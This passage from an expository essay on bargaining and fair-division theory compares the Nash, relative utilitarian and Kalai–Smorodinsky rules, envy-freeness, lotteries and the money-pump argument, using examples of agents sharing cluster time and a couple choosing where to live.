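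Unequal bargaining power has the same effect. Peitler also derives a weighted version of his rule, using additional axioms of continuity and independence. In the slot example, this version gives the slot for certain to an agent with a weight of 0.51, whereas the weighted Nash rule would give that agent the slot with probability 0.51.

### The batch

In the batch example, agent 1's best outcome is worth 68 and agent 2's is worth 8. The rule therefore maximises E[u₁]/68 + E[u₂]/8. By Borch's condition, the ratio of marginal utilities must equal the ratio of the weights in every state:

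2√w₂ = (1/8)/(1/68) = 8.5.

So √w₂ = 4.25, and agent 2 gets 18.06 hours from either batch. The expected utilities are 49.94 for agent 1 and 4.25 for agent 2.

Maximising the sum of scaled utilities gives agent 2 less than the 22.67 hours that Nash's rule guarantees it. At 22.67 hours, one more hour would add about 0.0131 to agent 2's scaled utility and take 0.0147 from agent 1's, so moving hours from agent 2 to agent 1 raises the sum. Nash's rule doesn't make this transfer because agent 2 has only 60 per cent of its best possible utility and agent 1 has 67 per cent, so the same scaled loss is a larger proportional loss for agent 2.

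With fixed weights, averaging over outcomes before adding up the utilities gives the same total as averaging afterwards. Igarashi and Oh use this fact to show that ex ante and ex post total welfare always coincide. But the relative utilitarian rule has this property only if the agents set their scales once, before they know how much they will receive. If they apply the rule after the batch arrives, agent 2 gets a quarter of it, either 9 or 25 hours, and the expected utilities are 51 for agent 1 and 4 for agent 2. Guaranteeing agent 2 16 hours in advance would have raised agent 1's expected utility to 52 and left agent 2's at 4.

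### Dependence on the best outcome

Because the scales depend on each agent's best feasible outcome, ruling out agreements that the rule would not have chosen can still change the result. Suppose the cluster's operator forbids giving agent 2 more than 25 hours of any batch. Agent 2's best outcome is now worth 5 instead of 8, so its utility gets a larger weight, and the rule gives it the full 25 hours, up from 18.06 without the limit. Under Nash's rule, agent 2 would get 22.67 hours with or without the limit.

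Peitler defends this kind of dependence by arguing that we can meaningfully compare the fraction of its best outcome that each agent achieves, but not the agents' raw utilities. By this measure, an agent that could never have had more than 25 hours is fully satisfied with 25. But the limit doesn't make agent 2 want the hours any more than it did before. Agent 2 could also gain by committing in advance never to accept more than 25 hours, so a designer would need to control which agreements count as feasible.

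A version of the rule without a disagreement point is even more sensitive. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms in 1999 for scaling each person's utility from 0 at their worst alternative to 1 at their best. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes, following Kenneth Arrow, that adding or removing a dominated alternative can change the ranking of the others. Suppose option A gives two agents utilities of 10 and 4, and option B gives them 6 and 9. With only these options, each has a scaled total of 1. Now add option C, which gives them 0 and 4 and is no better than A for either agent. Agent 1's scale now starts at 0, so B is worth 0.6 to it, and B's total rises to 1.6 while A's stays at 1.

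Peitler's rule avoids this particular problem. Its scale starts at the disagreement point, and a dominated agreement can't raise any agent's best outcome.

### When money can change hands

Sometimes utilities have a natural common unit, such as money. Peitler considers two agents who want the same item, one who would pay $100 for it and one who would pay $50. Scale invariance would require a rule to treat them as if both would pay $50. Dropping that axiom and restoring Nash's full independence of irrelevant alternatives leads to maximising the unscaled sum of utilities, which gives the item to the agent who would pay $100. The other agent gets nothing, unless the first can compensate it.

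Allowing such side payments changes the feasible set. Suppose Alice and Bob must agree how to divide 100 tokens, and neither gets anything if they fail. Alice can exchange each token for $0.01, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Each person's utility is proportional to the money they receive. If they can only divide the tokens, Nash's rule gives them 50 each, so Alice ends up with $0.50 and Bob with $500 million. Bob's much better exchange rate doesn't affect the split, because under Nash's rule it is equivalent to a change in the units of his utility.

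If Bob can pay Alice, they do best to give him all the tokens and share the resulting $1 billion. They can divide this money however they like, and the product of their gains is highest when each gets $500 million. Bob is then as well off as he was with 50 tokens, and Alice is about $500 million better off. Payments enlarge the feasible set, and Nash's rule applied to this larger set maximises the total and splits it equally.

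More generally, if T is the largest total the agents can produce and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs in money, agent 1 receives

d₁ + ½(T − d₁ − d₂)

and agent 2 receives the corresponding amount. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* describes this as splitting the surplus equally after compensating each user for the default option they give up. The default can matter a great deal. If Alice and Bob would each keep 50 tokens without an agreement, Alice gets about $250 million and Bob about $750 million.

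The relative utilitarian rule also gives all the tokens to Bob when payments are possible, but it doesn't determine how much he should pay. Each agent's best outcome is the whole $1 billion, so every division of the money gives scaled utilities that sum to 1.

Payments can also settle the dispute over the slot. Suppose the slot is worth $60 to each agent. One can take it and pay the other $30, so each gains $30 for certain. This is as good for each as a fair coin toss, and neither ends up with nothing. The ex ante and ex post Nash rules both select this arrangement. If the slot is worth $100 to agent 1 and $50 to agent 2, both rules give it to agent 1, who pays agent 2 $50.

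These results hold only if the agents have enough money to make the payments, can commit to paying, and each value an extra dollar the same however much money they already have. If an agent values extra dollars less as it gets richer, the size of a payment affects how much the next dollar is worth to it, and Nash's rule may not split the money equally. How much an agent would pay also depends on how much money it has, so a larger offer doesn't prove that it wants the slot more.

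## Equal relative gains, the worst-off agent and envy

The relative utilitarian rule measures what each agent gets as a fraction of its best outcome and maximises the sum of these fractions, so one agent's fraction can fall whenever another's rises by more. To treat the agents evenly, one could instead equalise the fractions, consider how well the worst-off agent does, or check whether any agent would prefer another's share.

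### Equal fractions of the best outcome

Let m₁ and m₂ again be the highest expected utilities that agents 1 and 2 could get, with disagreement worth zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses the efficient agreement at which

E[u₁]/m₁ = E[u₂]/m₂.

*Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* describes this rule as the scaled version of the egalitarian rule, as the relative utilitarian rule is the scaled version of the utilitarian one.

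Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that their rule is the only one for two agents that satisfies four axioms. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance from Nash's theory and replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set changes so that agent 1's best outcome stays the same and, for each payoff agent 1 could get, agent 2's highest possible payoff is at least as high as before. Monotonicity requires that agent 2 get no less than before.

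Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two agents can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery over these. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75). An upgrade to the cluster then adds an agreement worth (1, 0.7). Agent 2's prospects have improved. For example, it could now get 0.775 when agent 1 gets 0.75. But Nash's rule switches to the new agreement, whose product of utilities is 0.7 instead of 0.5625, and agent 2's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also starts at (0.75, 0.75), but after the upgrade it gives both agents 0.769. They use the new agreement with probability 10/13 and otherwise choose (0, 1).

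How serious agent 2's loss is depends on what the rule is for. As a prediction of what happens when agents bargain with threats, the loss is quite plausible, because agent 2 is in a weak position after the upgrade. It would accept up to a 9 per cent risk of breakdown to get 0.769 instead of 0.7, while agent 1 would accept up to a 23 per cent risk to keep 1 instead of 0.769. The loss is harder to defend when an operator has improved a shared cluster and must explain to one user why its service got worse.

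To prove that monotonicity leads to equal fractions, rescale the utilities so that each agent's best outcome is worth 1, and let (k, k) be the efficient agreement with equal fractions. Assume that agents can waste utility, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible. The smaller problem that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and lotteries over them is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require its solution to be (k, k). Restoring the other agreements doesn't change either agent's best outcome, so by monotonicity neither agent may get less than k. Since (k, k) is efficient, the solution must still be (k, k).

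No rule can satisfy both Nash's axioms and monotonicity, because the only rule that satisfies Nash's axioms is not monotonic. Giving up scale invariance removes the conflict. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that the egalitarian rule, which equalises the unscaled gains, fails only that requirement. De Clippel rebuilds Nash's rule from preferences over lotteries, and finds that the same can be done for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule only if the bargaining may involve several goods.

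In the slot example, both agents' best outcomes are worth 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a fair coin toss. If the operator caps agent 2's expected utility at 0.5, Nash's rule still selects a fair coin toss, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives agent 1 the slot with probability two thirds, so that each agent gets two thirds of its maximum expected utility.

In the batch example, agent 1 is risk-neutral, so an efficient contract still guarantees agent 2 a fixed number of hours c. Equal fractions require

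(68 − c)/68 = √c/8,

which gives c = 25.27. The expected utilities are 42.73 and 5.03, and each agent gets 63 per cent of its best. Agent 2 does better than under Nash's rule (22.67 hours) or the relative utilitarian rule (18.06). The agents also have a reason to settle before the batch arrives. If they waited, agent 2 would get 38.2 per cent of the batch, and the expected utilities would be 42.03 and 4.94, which is worse for both.

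The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on each agent's best outcome in the opposite way to the relative utilitarian rule. When the operator limits agent 2 to 25 hours of any batch, the relative utilitarian rule raises agent 2's share, as the previous section showed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule cuts it to 15.1 hours, because agent 2's best outcome is now lower and it needs less to reach the same fraction. An agent under this rule therefore has a reason to keep very favorable options open, even if it will never get them. Lifting the limit would take about 10 hours from agent 1, although it only adds possible agreements. The monotonicity axiom permits this loss because it applies only when agent 2's best outcome stays the same.

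With more than two agents, equal fractions can be wasteful. If the slot example had a third agent that gets utility 1 whoever uses the slot, a fair coin would give the three agents 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Equalising the fractions would cut the third agent to 0.5 without helping anyone. The usual fix is a leximin rule, which makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

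### The worst-off agent

A planner who cares most about the worst-off agent can maximise either the minimum expected utility, min(E[u₁], E[u₂]), or the expected minimum utility, E[min(u₁, u₂)]. In the slot example, the minimum expected utility is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.3 for the time-share, so a planner using this criterion tosses the coin. The expected minimum utility is 0 for the coin, because one agent always gets nothing, and 0.3 for the time-share, so a planner using that criterion chooses the time-share.

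The expected minimum can't exceed the minimum expected utility, because the smaller utility in each outcome is no larger than either agent's utility. The two differ when one agent does worse in some outcomes and the other does worse in others. Unlike the expected product, the expected minimum doesn't favour a gamble that always gives both agents the same utility over a certain outcome with the same expected utilities. If both get 0.9 or both get 0.1 with equal chances, the expected minimum is 0.5, the same as when each gets 0.5 for certain.

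Both criteria need a way to compare the agents' utilities. In the batch example, one can use each agent's fraction of its best expected utility. The minimum expected fraction is then highest under the Kalai–Smorodinsky contract. Maximising the expected minimum fraction instead means equalising the fractions within each batch:

| Agent 2's hours (small batch, large batch) | Minimum expected fraction | Expected minimum fraction |
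|---|---|---|
| 25.27, 25.27 | 0.628 | 0.393 |
| 9.63, 43.77 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

Both agents expect less from the second contract, so the expected minimum violates ex ante Pareto, as the ex post Nash rule does. The second contract protects agent 1 from getting only 10.73 hours when the small batch arrives, but agent 1 is risk-neutral and would rather have more hours on average.

The allocation that maximizes the minimum expected utility depends on the units used to measure each agent's utility. If the planner compared agent 1's hours directly with the square root of agent 2's, agent 2 would get all 36 hours of the small batch and 84.8 hours of the large one. If agent 1's utility were counted in tens of hours instead, agent 2 would get 21.6 hours whichever batch arrived. Aziz and Brown (2020) point out in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* that scaling down an agent's utilities gives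 it priority under the leximin rule but does not change which allocation maximizes the product of utilities.

*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* applies both criteria to siting a shared facility, where distance already provides a common unit. Each agent reports its location and wants the facility nearby. The procedure must be strategyproof, meaning here that no agent can reduce its expected distance by lying. The paper compares the largest expected distance and the expected largest distance with what the best possible site would achieve, and judges each procedure by its worst-case ratio, where 1 is perfect.

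If the agents live along a line, the procedure can toss a coin to choose between the leftmost and rightmost reported locations. Suppose these are 2 km apart. Each agent's expected distance from the facility is then 1 km, because its distances to the two ends add up to 2 km. Placing the facility at the midpoint would also leave the furthest agent 1 km away, so the coin toss has a ratio of 1 for the largest expected distance. An agent can't bring either end closer to itself by making a false report. But after the toss, some agent is always 2 km away, so the ratio for the expected largest distance is 2. The best strategyproof procedure reduces this to 1.5.

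| Where the agents are | Best ratio for largest expected distance | Best ratio for expected largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| On a line | 1 | 1.5 |
| On a plane | between 1.09 and 1.598 | between 1.605 and 2 |
| In a space of many dimensions | close to 2 | close to 2 |

Always using one chosen agent's location already guarantees a ratio of 2, so in many dimensions randomising hardly helps by either measure. On the line, the coin is useful because it removes the motive to lie, which is a different advantage from the one it has in the slot example. The midpoint, unlike the time-share, wastes nothing, and it would be ideal by both measures if the agents told the truth.

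### Envy before and after the uncertainty resolves

An agent envies another if it would prefer the other's share to its own. An allocation is envy-free if no agent envies another. Each agent judges all the shares by its own utilities, so the test doesn't need a common unit or a disagreement point. In the slot example, the time-share is always envy-free. The fair coin is envy-free before the toss, since both agents have the same chance of winning, but afterwards the loser envies the winner.

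In the batch example, the three scale-invariant rules that respect ex ante Pareto all choose contracts under which agent 2 envies agent 1 before the batch arrives. Nash's contract guarantees agent 2 a utility of 4.76, but agent 2 would get an expected utility of 6.22 from agent 1's share, which is either 13.33 or 77.33 hours. An efficient contract is envy-free ex ante only if it guarantees agent 2 between about 29.7 and 34 hours. Agent 2 prefers agent 1's share if it is guaranteed less than this, and agent 1 prefers agent 2's share if agent 2 is guaranteed more.

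The agents can rule out envy after the batch arrives, without wasting any hours, only by splitting each batch equally, which gives each agent 18 or 50 hours. The equal split is also envy-free ex ante, but it is inefficient because agent 2 would be just as happy with a guaranteed 32 hours, which would raise agent 1's average from 34 hours to 36.

When items are indivisible, an allocation that is envy-free ex ante can be almost certain to cause envy ex post. In Igarashi and Oh's fishing example, the allocation that is envy-free ex ante avoids envy ex post with probability 0.0099, compared with 0.99 for the unequal allocation. The first allocation does so only if Sam finds salmon, which has probability 0.01, and his ground has no tuna, which has probability 0.99.

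The contrast is even sharper when both people value an item identically, as with the 100 one-dollar bills and the lottery ticket. If one person gets all the bills and the other gets the ticket, the shares are equal on average, but one person is certain to envy the other after the draw. If they split the bills equally and one also gets the ticket, there is a 0.99 probability that neither will envy the other afterwards.

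These examples rely on one item being much riskier than the others. Igarashi and Oh's Theorem 4.2 describes a case in which the two standards agree. There are two agents, and each item's value has the same probability distribution for both but is drawn independently for each. Every item's value is also a sum of independent draws from one common distribution, so one item might be worth a single draw and another the sum of ten. Under these conditions, any allocation that is envy-free ex ante has the highest possible chance of being envy-free ex post.

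For example, suppose there are two items, and each is independently equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to each agent. If the agents take one each, an agent is envious only when its own item is worth 0 to it and the other is worth 1. Each agent therefore avoids envy with probability 3/4, and both avoid it with probability 9/16. If one agent takes both items, the other avoids envy only when both items are worth 0 to it, which has probability 1/4.

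The proof's main idea is easiest to see when ties are impossible. If agent 1 has probability p of preferring its own bundle, agent 2 has probability 1 − p of preferring its own, because both face the same distributions. The chance that neither is envious is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, and equal expected bundles achieve this. Even the best allocation therefore has only a 25 per cent chance of avoiding envy ex post, and with three agents the maximum is 1 in 27.

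The two standards also agree for any number of agents if the values follow Poisson distributions, which describe counts of random events such as the fish caught in a day, and each item has the same average value for every agent. With three or more agents, the result can fail for other distributions, even if every item has the same distribution. It holds if the common distribution gives no single value a positive probability, or if it belongs to the log-concave class of single-peaked distributions, which includes the Poisson. These results save a designer some work because expected values are easy to compare, whereas the probability of ex post envy can be very hard to compute even for two agents.

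### Lotteries that limit envy afterwards

When the uncertainty comes from a lottery the designer runs, the designer can choose which results are possible. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, ask whether a lottery over allocations of indivisible items can be envy-free ex ante and nearly envy-free in every result. Their ex post standard is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which allows one agent to envy another only if removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy.

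Letting the agents take turns picking items in a random order satisfies EF1, but one agent can still envy another ex ante. Suppose three agents each pick one of three items, which agent 1 values at 1.1, 1 and 0.6. Agents 1 and 3 both like item 1 best. Agent 2 likes item 2 best and gets it in five of the six possible orders. Agent 1 gets 0.917 on average, but it would average 0.933 with agent 2's chances of getting each item.

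Freeman and colleagues instead adapt a procedure called probabilistic serial. All agents "eat" their favourite available items at the same speed, and the fraction an agent eats of an item becomes its probability of getting that item. In their version, the eating stops when each agent has eaten one item's worth. A random draw then gives each agent one whole item with those probabilities, and the procedure repeats with the remaining items.

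Suppose agent 1 ranks four items in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and agent 2 ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Each eats half of item 1, then agent 1 eats half of item 2 and agent 2 eats half of item 3. A fair coin decides whether agent 1 gets item 1 and agent 2 gets item 3, or agent 1 gets item 2 and agent 2 gets item 1. In the first case, items 2 and 4 remain. Both agents prefer item 2, so another fair coin decides who gets it.

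No agent envies another ex ante because each is always eating its favourite available item. EF1 holds because each item an agent receives is at least as good for it as anything left for later rounds. Agent 1's first item is at least as good for it as agent 2's second, its second is at least as good as agent 2's third, and so on. Agent 1 therefore doesn't envy agent 2 once agent 2's first item is removed.

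This lottery can be inefficient. In the example, agent 1 has a 25 per cent chance of getting item 3 and agent 2 has a 25 per cent chance of getting item 2, so both would gain by swapping those chances. Aziz (2020), in *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, shows that a lottery can keep the probabilities from the original eating procedure and still satisfy EF1 in every result. Agent 1 then always gets item 2, agent 2 always gets item 3, and a fair coin decides who gets item 1 and who gets item 4. This removes any inefficiency detectable from the agents' rankings alone.

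Freeman and colleagues prove that no procedure can satisfy both fairness standards and always remove inefficiency that depends on how strongly agents prefer items. Suppose agent 1 values two items at 1 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 3. EF1 requires each agent to get one item. To avoid envy ex ante, they must toss a fair coin for the second item, which gives them expected utilities of 1.5 and 2. If agent 1 instead always got the first item and had a 25 per cent chance of also getting the second, agent 1's expected utility would still be 1.5 and agent 2's would rise to 2.25. But a quarter of the time agent 1 would get both items and agent 2 nothing, which violates EF1.

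A draw can be inefficient even if every possible result is efficient. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, give an example with five agents who each approve or disapprove of four options. Agents 1 and 5 approve of the first option, and agents 2 and 3 approve of the second. Both options are efficient, but a coin toss between them gives agent 4 no chance of a result it approves of. Agents 1, 3 and 4 approve of the third option, and agents 2 and 5 approve of the fourth. A coin toss between those two gives all five agents an even chance of a result they approve of, so agent 4 gains and nobody loses.

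These guarantees don't settle the choice in the slot example. A fair coin flip is envy-free ex ante, and its outcome satisfies EF1 because removing the only slot from the winner leaves nothing to envy. EF1 limits inequality when there are many items of similar value, but it doesn't protect the loser when there is only one item.

### Envy under Nash's rule

In the two-item example, Nash's rule selects the efficient lottery that violates EF1 when disagreement is worth zero. That lottery is envy-free ex ante, which follows from a more general result. Aziz and Brown note that maximising the product of utilities gives the same result as a market with equal budgets if agents can take any amount of each good and each agent's utility is the sum of the values of what it gets. Nobody envies anyone in such a market, because each agent could have bought any other's share. The batch example lacks this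 property because agent 2's utility isn't proportional to its hours.

The connection can also fail when each agent must receive exactly one item. Aziz and Brown give an example with five agents and five items, where each agent has utility 1 for items it wants and 0 for the others. Agent 1 wants only item 1, agent 2 wants items 1 and 2, agents 3 and 4 want only item 2, and agent 5 wants the other three. If they can't agree, each gets a random item, so agent 1 has a disagreement utility of 0.2 and agent 2 has 0.4. Nash's rule gives each of the first four agents a gain of 0.25. In their solution, agent 1 gets item 1 with probability 9/20 and agent 2 gets it with probability 11/20. Agent 1 therefore envies agent 2, which has a higher disagreement utility because it wants two items.

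If disagreement were worth zero to everyone, Nash's rule would give each of the first four agents a 50 per cent chance of an item it wants, and there would be no envy. In other cases, a zero disagreement point can cause envy. Suppose two agents must each get one of two items, worth 3 and 2 to agent 1, and 1 and 0 to agent 2. With disagreement at zero, Nash's rule always gives agent 2 the better item, because the product of the agents' values is then 2 × 1 = 2, compared with 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for a fair coin toss, so agent 1 envies agent 2. If disagreement instead means assigning the items by a fair coin toss, any other odds would leave one agent worse off than disagreement, so the agents can only agree to the fair toss, and neither envies the other.

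## Whether a group may prefer a coin toss and must keep to the result

When two agents have equal claims to the slot, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both favour tossing a fair coin over giving the slot to one of them. A group that maximises expected utility can't have this preference. After the toss, the loser would like to bargain again, so a group that prefers the coin needs a reason to refuse.

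### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used the coin toss to object to Harsanyi's theorem. In his example, a government must give one indivisible good to one of two identical people, A and B. As with the slot, independence requires the government to be indifferent between giving the good to A outright and tossing a fair coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives B a fair chance. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, agree, but they mention that indifference might be justified because exactly one person gets the good under either policy.

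Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do not make decisions fairer. Even if they did, he argued, officials would not need to hold them, because chance has already decided the talents and circumstances people are born with. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". In one of his examples, a government could use genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes at random. Few people would think this morally better than leaving the genes as they are.

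Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but think the example is compatible with Diamond's view. A toss is called for only when the options are equally good at that moment, given the chances people have already had. If a fair natural lottery has already taken place, a second draw may add nothing or even do harm. In the slot example, serving the first request already works as a coin toss if each agent's request was equally likely to arrive first, but not if agent 1 has a faster connection. Epstein and Segal leave open how far back one should look for earlier draws, so their model doesn't determine which natural lotteries count.

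A preference for tossing a coin also seems to lead to endless tosses. Suppose agent 1 wins the toss for the slot. If the agents then apply Nash's rule again, it still ranks a toss above giving the slot to agent 1. The same happens after every toss, so nobody ever gets the slot.

Epstein and Segal solve this by judging each remaining option together with what might have happened instead. Agent 1 has won, but agent 2 had a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the agents keep to the result, each had an overall chance of one half, and the product of their chances is 0.25. If they toss again whenever agent 1 wins, agent 1's overall chance is one quarter and agent 2's is three quarters, so the product is 0.1875. The first product is larger, so the group keeps to the result. In effect, it now gives agent 2 less weight because agent 2 has already had its chance.

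Epstein and Segal drop independence but keep some consistency through a weaker axiom, mixture symmetry. If a group is indifferent between two prospects, it must also be indifferent between, for example, a lottery that gives a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second, and a lottery with those chances swapped. They add that when the group is indifferent between two prospects but its members disagree about which is better, a coin toss between them must be strictly better than either. Together with efficiency and continuity, these axioms require the group to maximise a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities.

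Nash's product is such a function with two agents but not with three, where it can violate mixture symmetry. For example, two prospects with expected utilities of (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4. A lottery that gives the first prospect with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 has a product of 5.56, but swapping the probabilities lowers it to 5.33.

### Why a coin seems fair

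Peitler suggests that much of the coin's appeal has little to do with the lottery itself. Besides breaking ties, a toss stops a biased arbitrator from giving the item to a favourite. People may also care about the procedure, and prefer losing a public toss to being passed over and winning one to being favoured. Even an arbitrator who maximises expected utility can take such feelings into account. To set aside both bias and these feelings, Peitler imagines an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and asks whether we would still give up rationality for the toss.

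The secret toss is a useful test, but it removes only the value of being seen to be treated equally. Agent 2 still has a 50 per cent chance of getting the slot, so it would prefer a secret toss to a direct award to agent 1 even if it didn't care about procedures. Peitler can answer that agent 1 loses exactly as much as agent 2 gains. The remaining dispute is whether dividing the chances evenly has any value when it doesn't increase the total.

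Peitler thinks a fair arbitrator must give every agent equal consideration, but not necessarily equal prospects. As an example, he cites the American Arbitration Association, which asks its arbitrators to be fair and reports that they decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence about coin tosses, because in most disputes one side probably has the better case.

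The concern about bias is also harder to dismiss in practice than in theory. Epstein and Segal describe the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped throw passengers off an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, because a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. A user who can't inspect a scheduler's code has the same two reasons to want a verifiable coin toss.

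### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant's case against the independence axiom doesn't require a coin toss. Alice and Bob, a married couple, are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob might also get a job in California, which would be much better than either city for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They estimate an 80 per cent chance that he will get the offer. The following utilities fit this example, with disagreement worth zero to both.

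| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| California | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |

If California weren't a possibility, Nash's rule would send them to Boston. With the job offer pending, they need a plan for both cases. They will go to California if they can, so they only have to choose a fallback:

- With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 0.6 and Bob expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, so the product is 1.56.
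- With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 and Bob expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.44, so the product is 1.66.

Under Nash's rule, the fallback is now Atlanta. Switching from Boston raises Alice's expected utility by 13 per cent and lowers Bob's by only 6 per cent, because Bob already expects so much from California. If the chance of an offer were below 10 per cent, the fallback would be Boston. Between 10 and 50 per cent, it would be a weighted coin toss between the two cities, and above 50 per cent it would be Atlanta.

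This violates independence. The two plans are the same if Bob gets the offer, so the axiom requires the couple to rank them by comparing Atlanta with Boston alone. Garrabrant thinks the couple is right to reject the axiom. They want to treat each other fairly, and whether a fallback is fair depends on what each of them stood to gain in the other case.

### The money pump

The usual argument against such preferences is that someone could exploit them. Suppose the couple's initial plan has Boston as the fallback. A broker offers to change it to Atlanta for a fee that costs each of them 0.01 in utility. They accept, because the product rises from 1.56 to 1.63 even after the fee. If Bob doesn't get the job, the broker offers to change Atlanta back to Boston for another 0.01 each. If the couple bargains from scratch at that point, they accept and have paid twice for the fallback they started with.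 If Bob gets the job, they have paid once for nothing. So they lose money whatever happens. Economists call this a money pump or a Dutch book.

Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the second trade. They chose Atlanta because Bob had a good chance of California, and the plan is still fair to both even though he didn't get it. He calls the couple updateless because they still take into account the possibilities that didn't occur. Epstein and Segal's method gives the same answer, because it scores each option after the bad news together with the 80 per cent chance of California that the couple had beforehand.

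Borch's result implies that the plan Nash's rule selects also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the other's expected utility. When the couple agrees on the plan, the weights are 2.44 for Alice and 0.68 for Bob. With these weights, Atlanta scores 2.58 and Boston 2.14, so a couple that keeps its original weights stays with Atlanta when the offer fails. From the moment of agreement, such a couple can act as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, so nobody can exploit it with a money pump, and it violates independence only in how it sets the weights.

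But the couple consists of two people, and Bob would now get 1 instead of 0.2 if they reopened the question, so something has to hold him to the agreement. He might keep his promise because breaking it would upset Alice, but then going to Boston is no longer the same option as before, and the original utilities don't describe his choice. A contract that someone else enforces, or a program that neither agent can alter, avoids this complication.

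Garrabrant goes further and suggests that the couple should choose Atlanta even if they never discussed a fallback, because they would have agreed to it if they had. This is much harder to defend to Bob. With an actual agreement, he took on the risk of Atlanta in return for Alice accepting the same terms, but without one he can only be told that he would have agreed.

### Paying compensation instead

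Some critics of Garrabrant's example think the couple should insure each other, so that if the offer fails, they go to Boston and Bob compensates Alice. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one. If he gives her 0.5, Alice has 1.1 and Bob has 0.5, and both are better off than in Atlanta.

Payments of this kind also remove the need for commitment. If the couple bargains before the news, the largest total they can expect is 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 3.2, and Nash's rule gives each 1.6. If they wait, each gets 1.8 in California (half of 3.6) or 0.8 in Boston (half of 1.6), which again averages 1.6. Neither gains by reopening the bargain or by delaying it.

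Garrabrant accepts that the couple should maximise their total utility and pay compensation if they can transfer it at a fixed rate. He chose a large decision so that compensation would not obviously be possible. The objection is therefore strong for agents that trade in credits or money, but doesn't apply to agents that have nothing suitable to pay with.

Letting utilities depend on the event also avoids the conflict. The couple could treat "Atlanta after a failed application" and "Atlanta when there was never an application" as different outcomes, each with its own utility. They can then prefer Boston in one situation and Atlanta in the other without violating independence, since the axiom concerns mixtures of the same outcomes.

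This makes the couple's choices consistent, but it doesn't explain where the new utilities come from. Neither Alice nor Bob finds Atlanta better or worse because of the application. The couple ranks it higher only because of what Bob might have had, and the independence axiom was supposed to exclude that kind of consideration. If outcomes can include anything that might have happened instead, almost any pattern of choice satisfies the axiom.

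A related objection is that a couple has no preferences of its own, only a procedure for making joint decisions. Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences when the couple doesn't, since a single person also has to balance conflicting desires. But if the objection is right, violating independence is less of a problem for the couple, because the axiom is about rational preferences, though the couple would still want to avoid paying the broker.

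### When choosing afresh makes both agents worse off

Reopening the agreement in the Atlanta example helps Bob and hurts Alice, but in other cases it hurts everyone. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that this can happen under a class of rules that give priority to people with worse prospects. These rules apply a function f to each person's expected well-being and add up the results, where f rises more slowly at higher levels. If f is the logarithm and disagreement is worth zero, maximising this sum is the same as maximising Nash's product.

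Suppose a fair coin decides which of two choices a group will face. After heads, the group can give Alice and Bob 1 each, or give Alice 1.9 and Bob 0.5. After tails, it can give them 1 each, or give Alice 0.5 and Bob 1.9. Nash's rule selects 1 each after either result, because the product of the two amounts is 1 for the equal option and 0.95 for the unequal one. But if the group had planned to choose the unequal option both times, Alice and Bob would each have expected 1.2 before the toss. Choosing after the coin lands therefore lowers what both can expect, although the rule satisfies ex ante Pareto in each separate choice.

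Epstein and Segal give an example in which the agents create the chance themselves. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and two units of money. The first unit of money a person gets is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. Nash's rule tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money, so each expects 7. But once someone has won the health, applying the rule again gives both units of money to the loser, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If both know this will happen, each expects only 6.5.

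The ex post Nash rule never reverses itself like this, because it evaluates each outcome separately. In Alice and Bob's case, it selects Boston as the fallback both before and after the news. In Gustafsson's example, it selects 1 each at every stage. But it would reject the better plan even if the group could commit to that plan in advance. Gustafsson argues that ex ante rules lose much of their advantage over ex post rules if the group makes each choice separately.

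One might object that the better plan isn't really available if the group knows it will abandon that plan later. Gustafsson replies that the group would abandon the plan only because of the rule it follows, and that rule is what we are assessing. This reply works for a single planner but is less convincing for independent agents, since each may have good reason to doubt that the other will comply, whatever rule they claim to follow.

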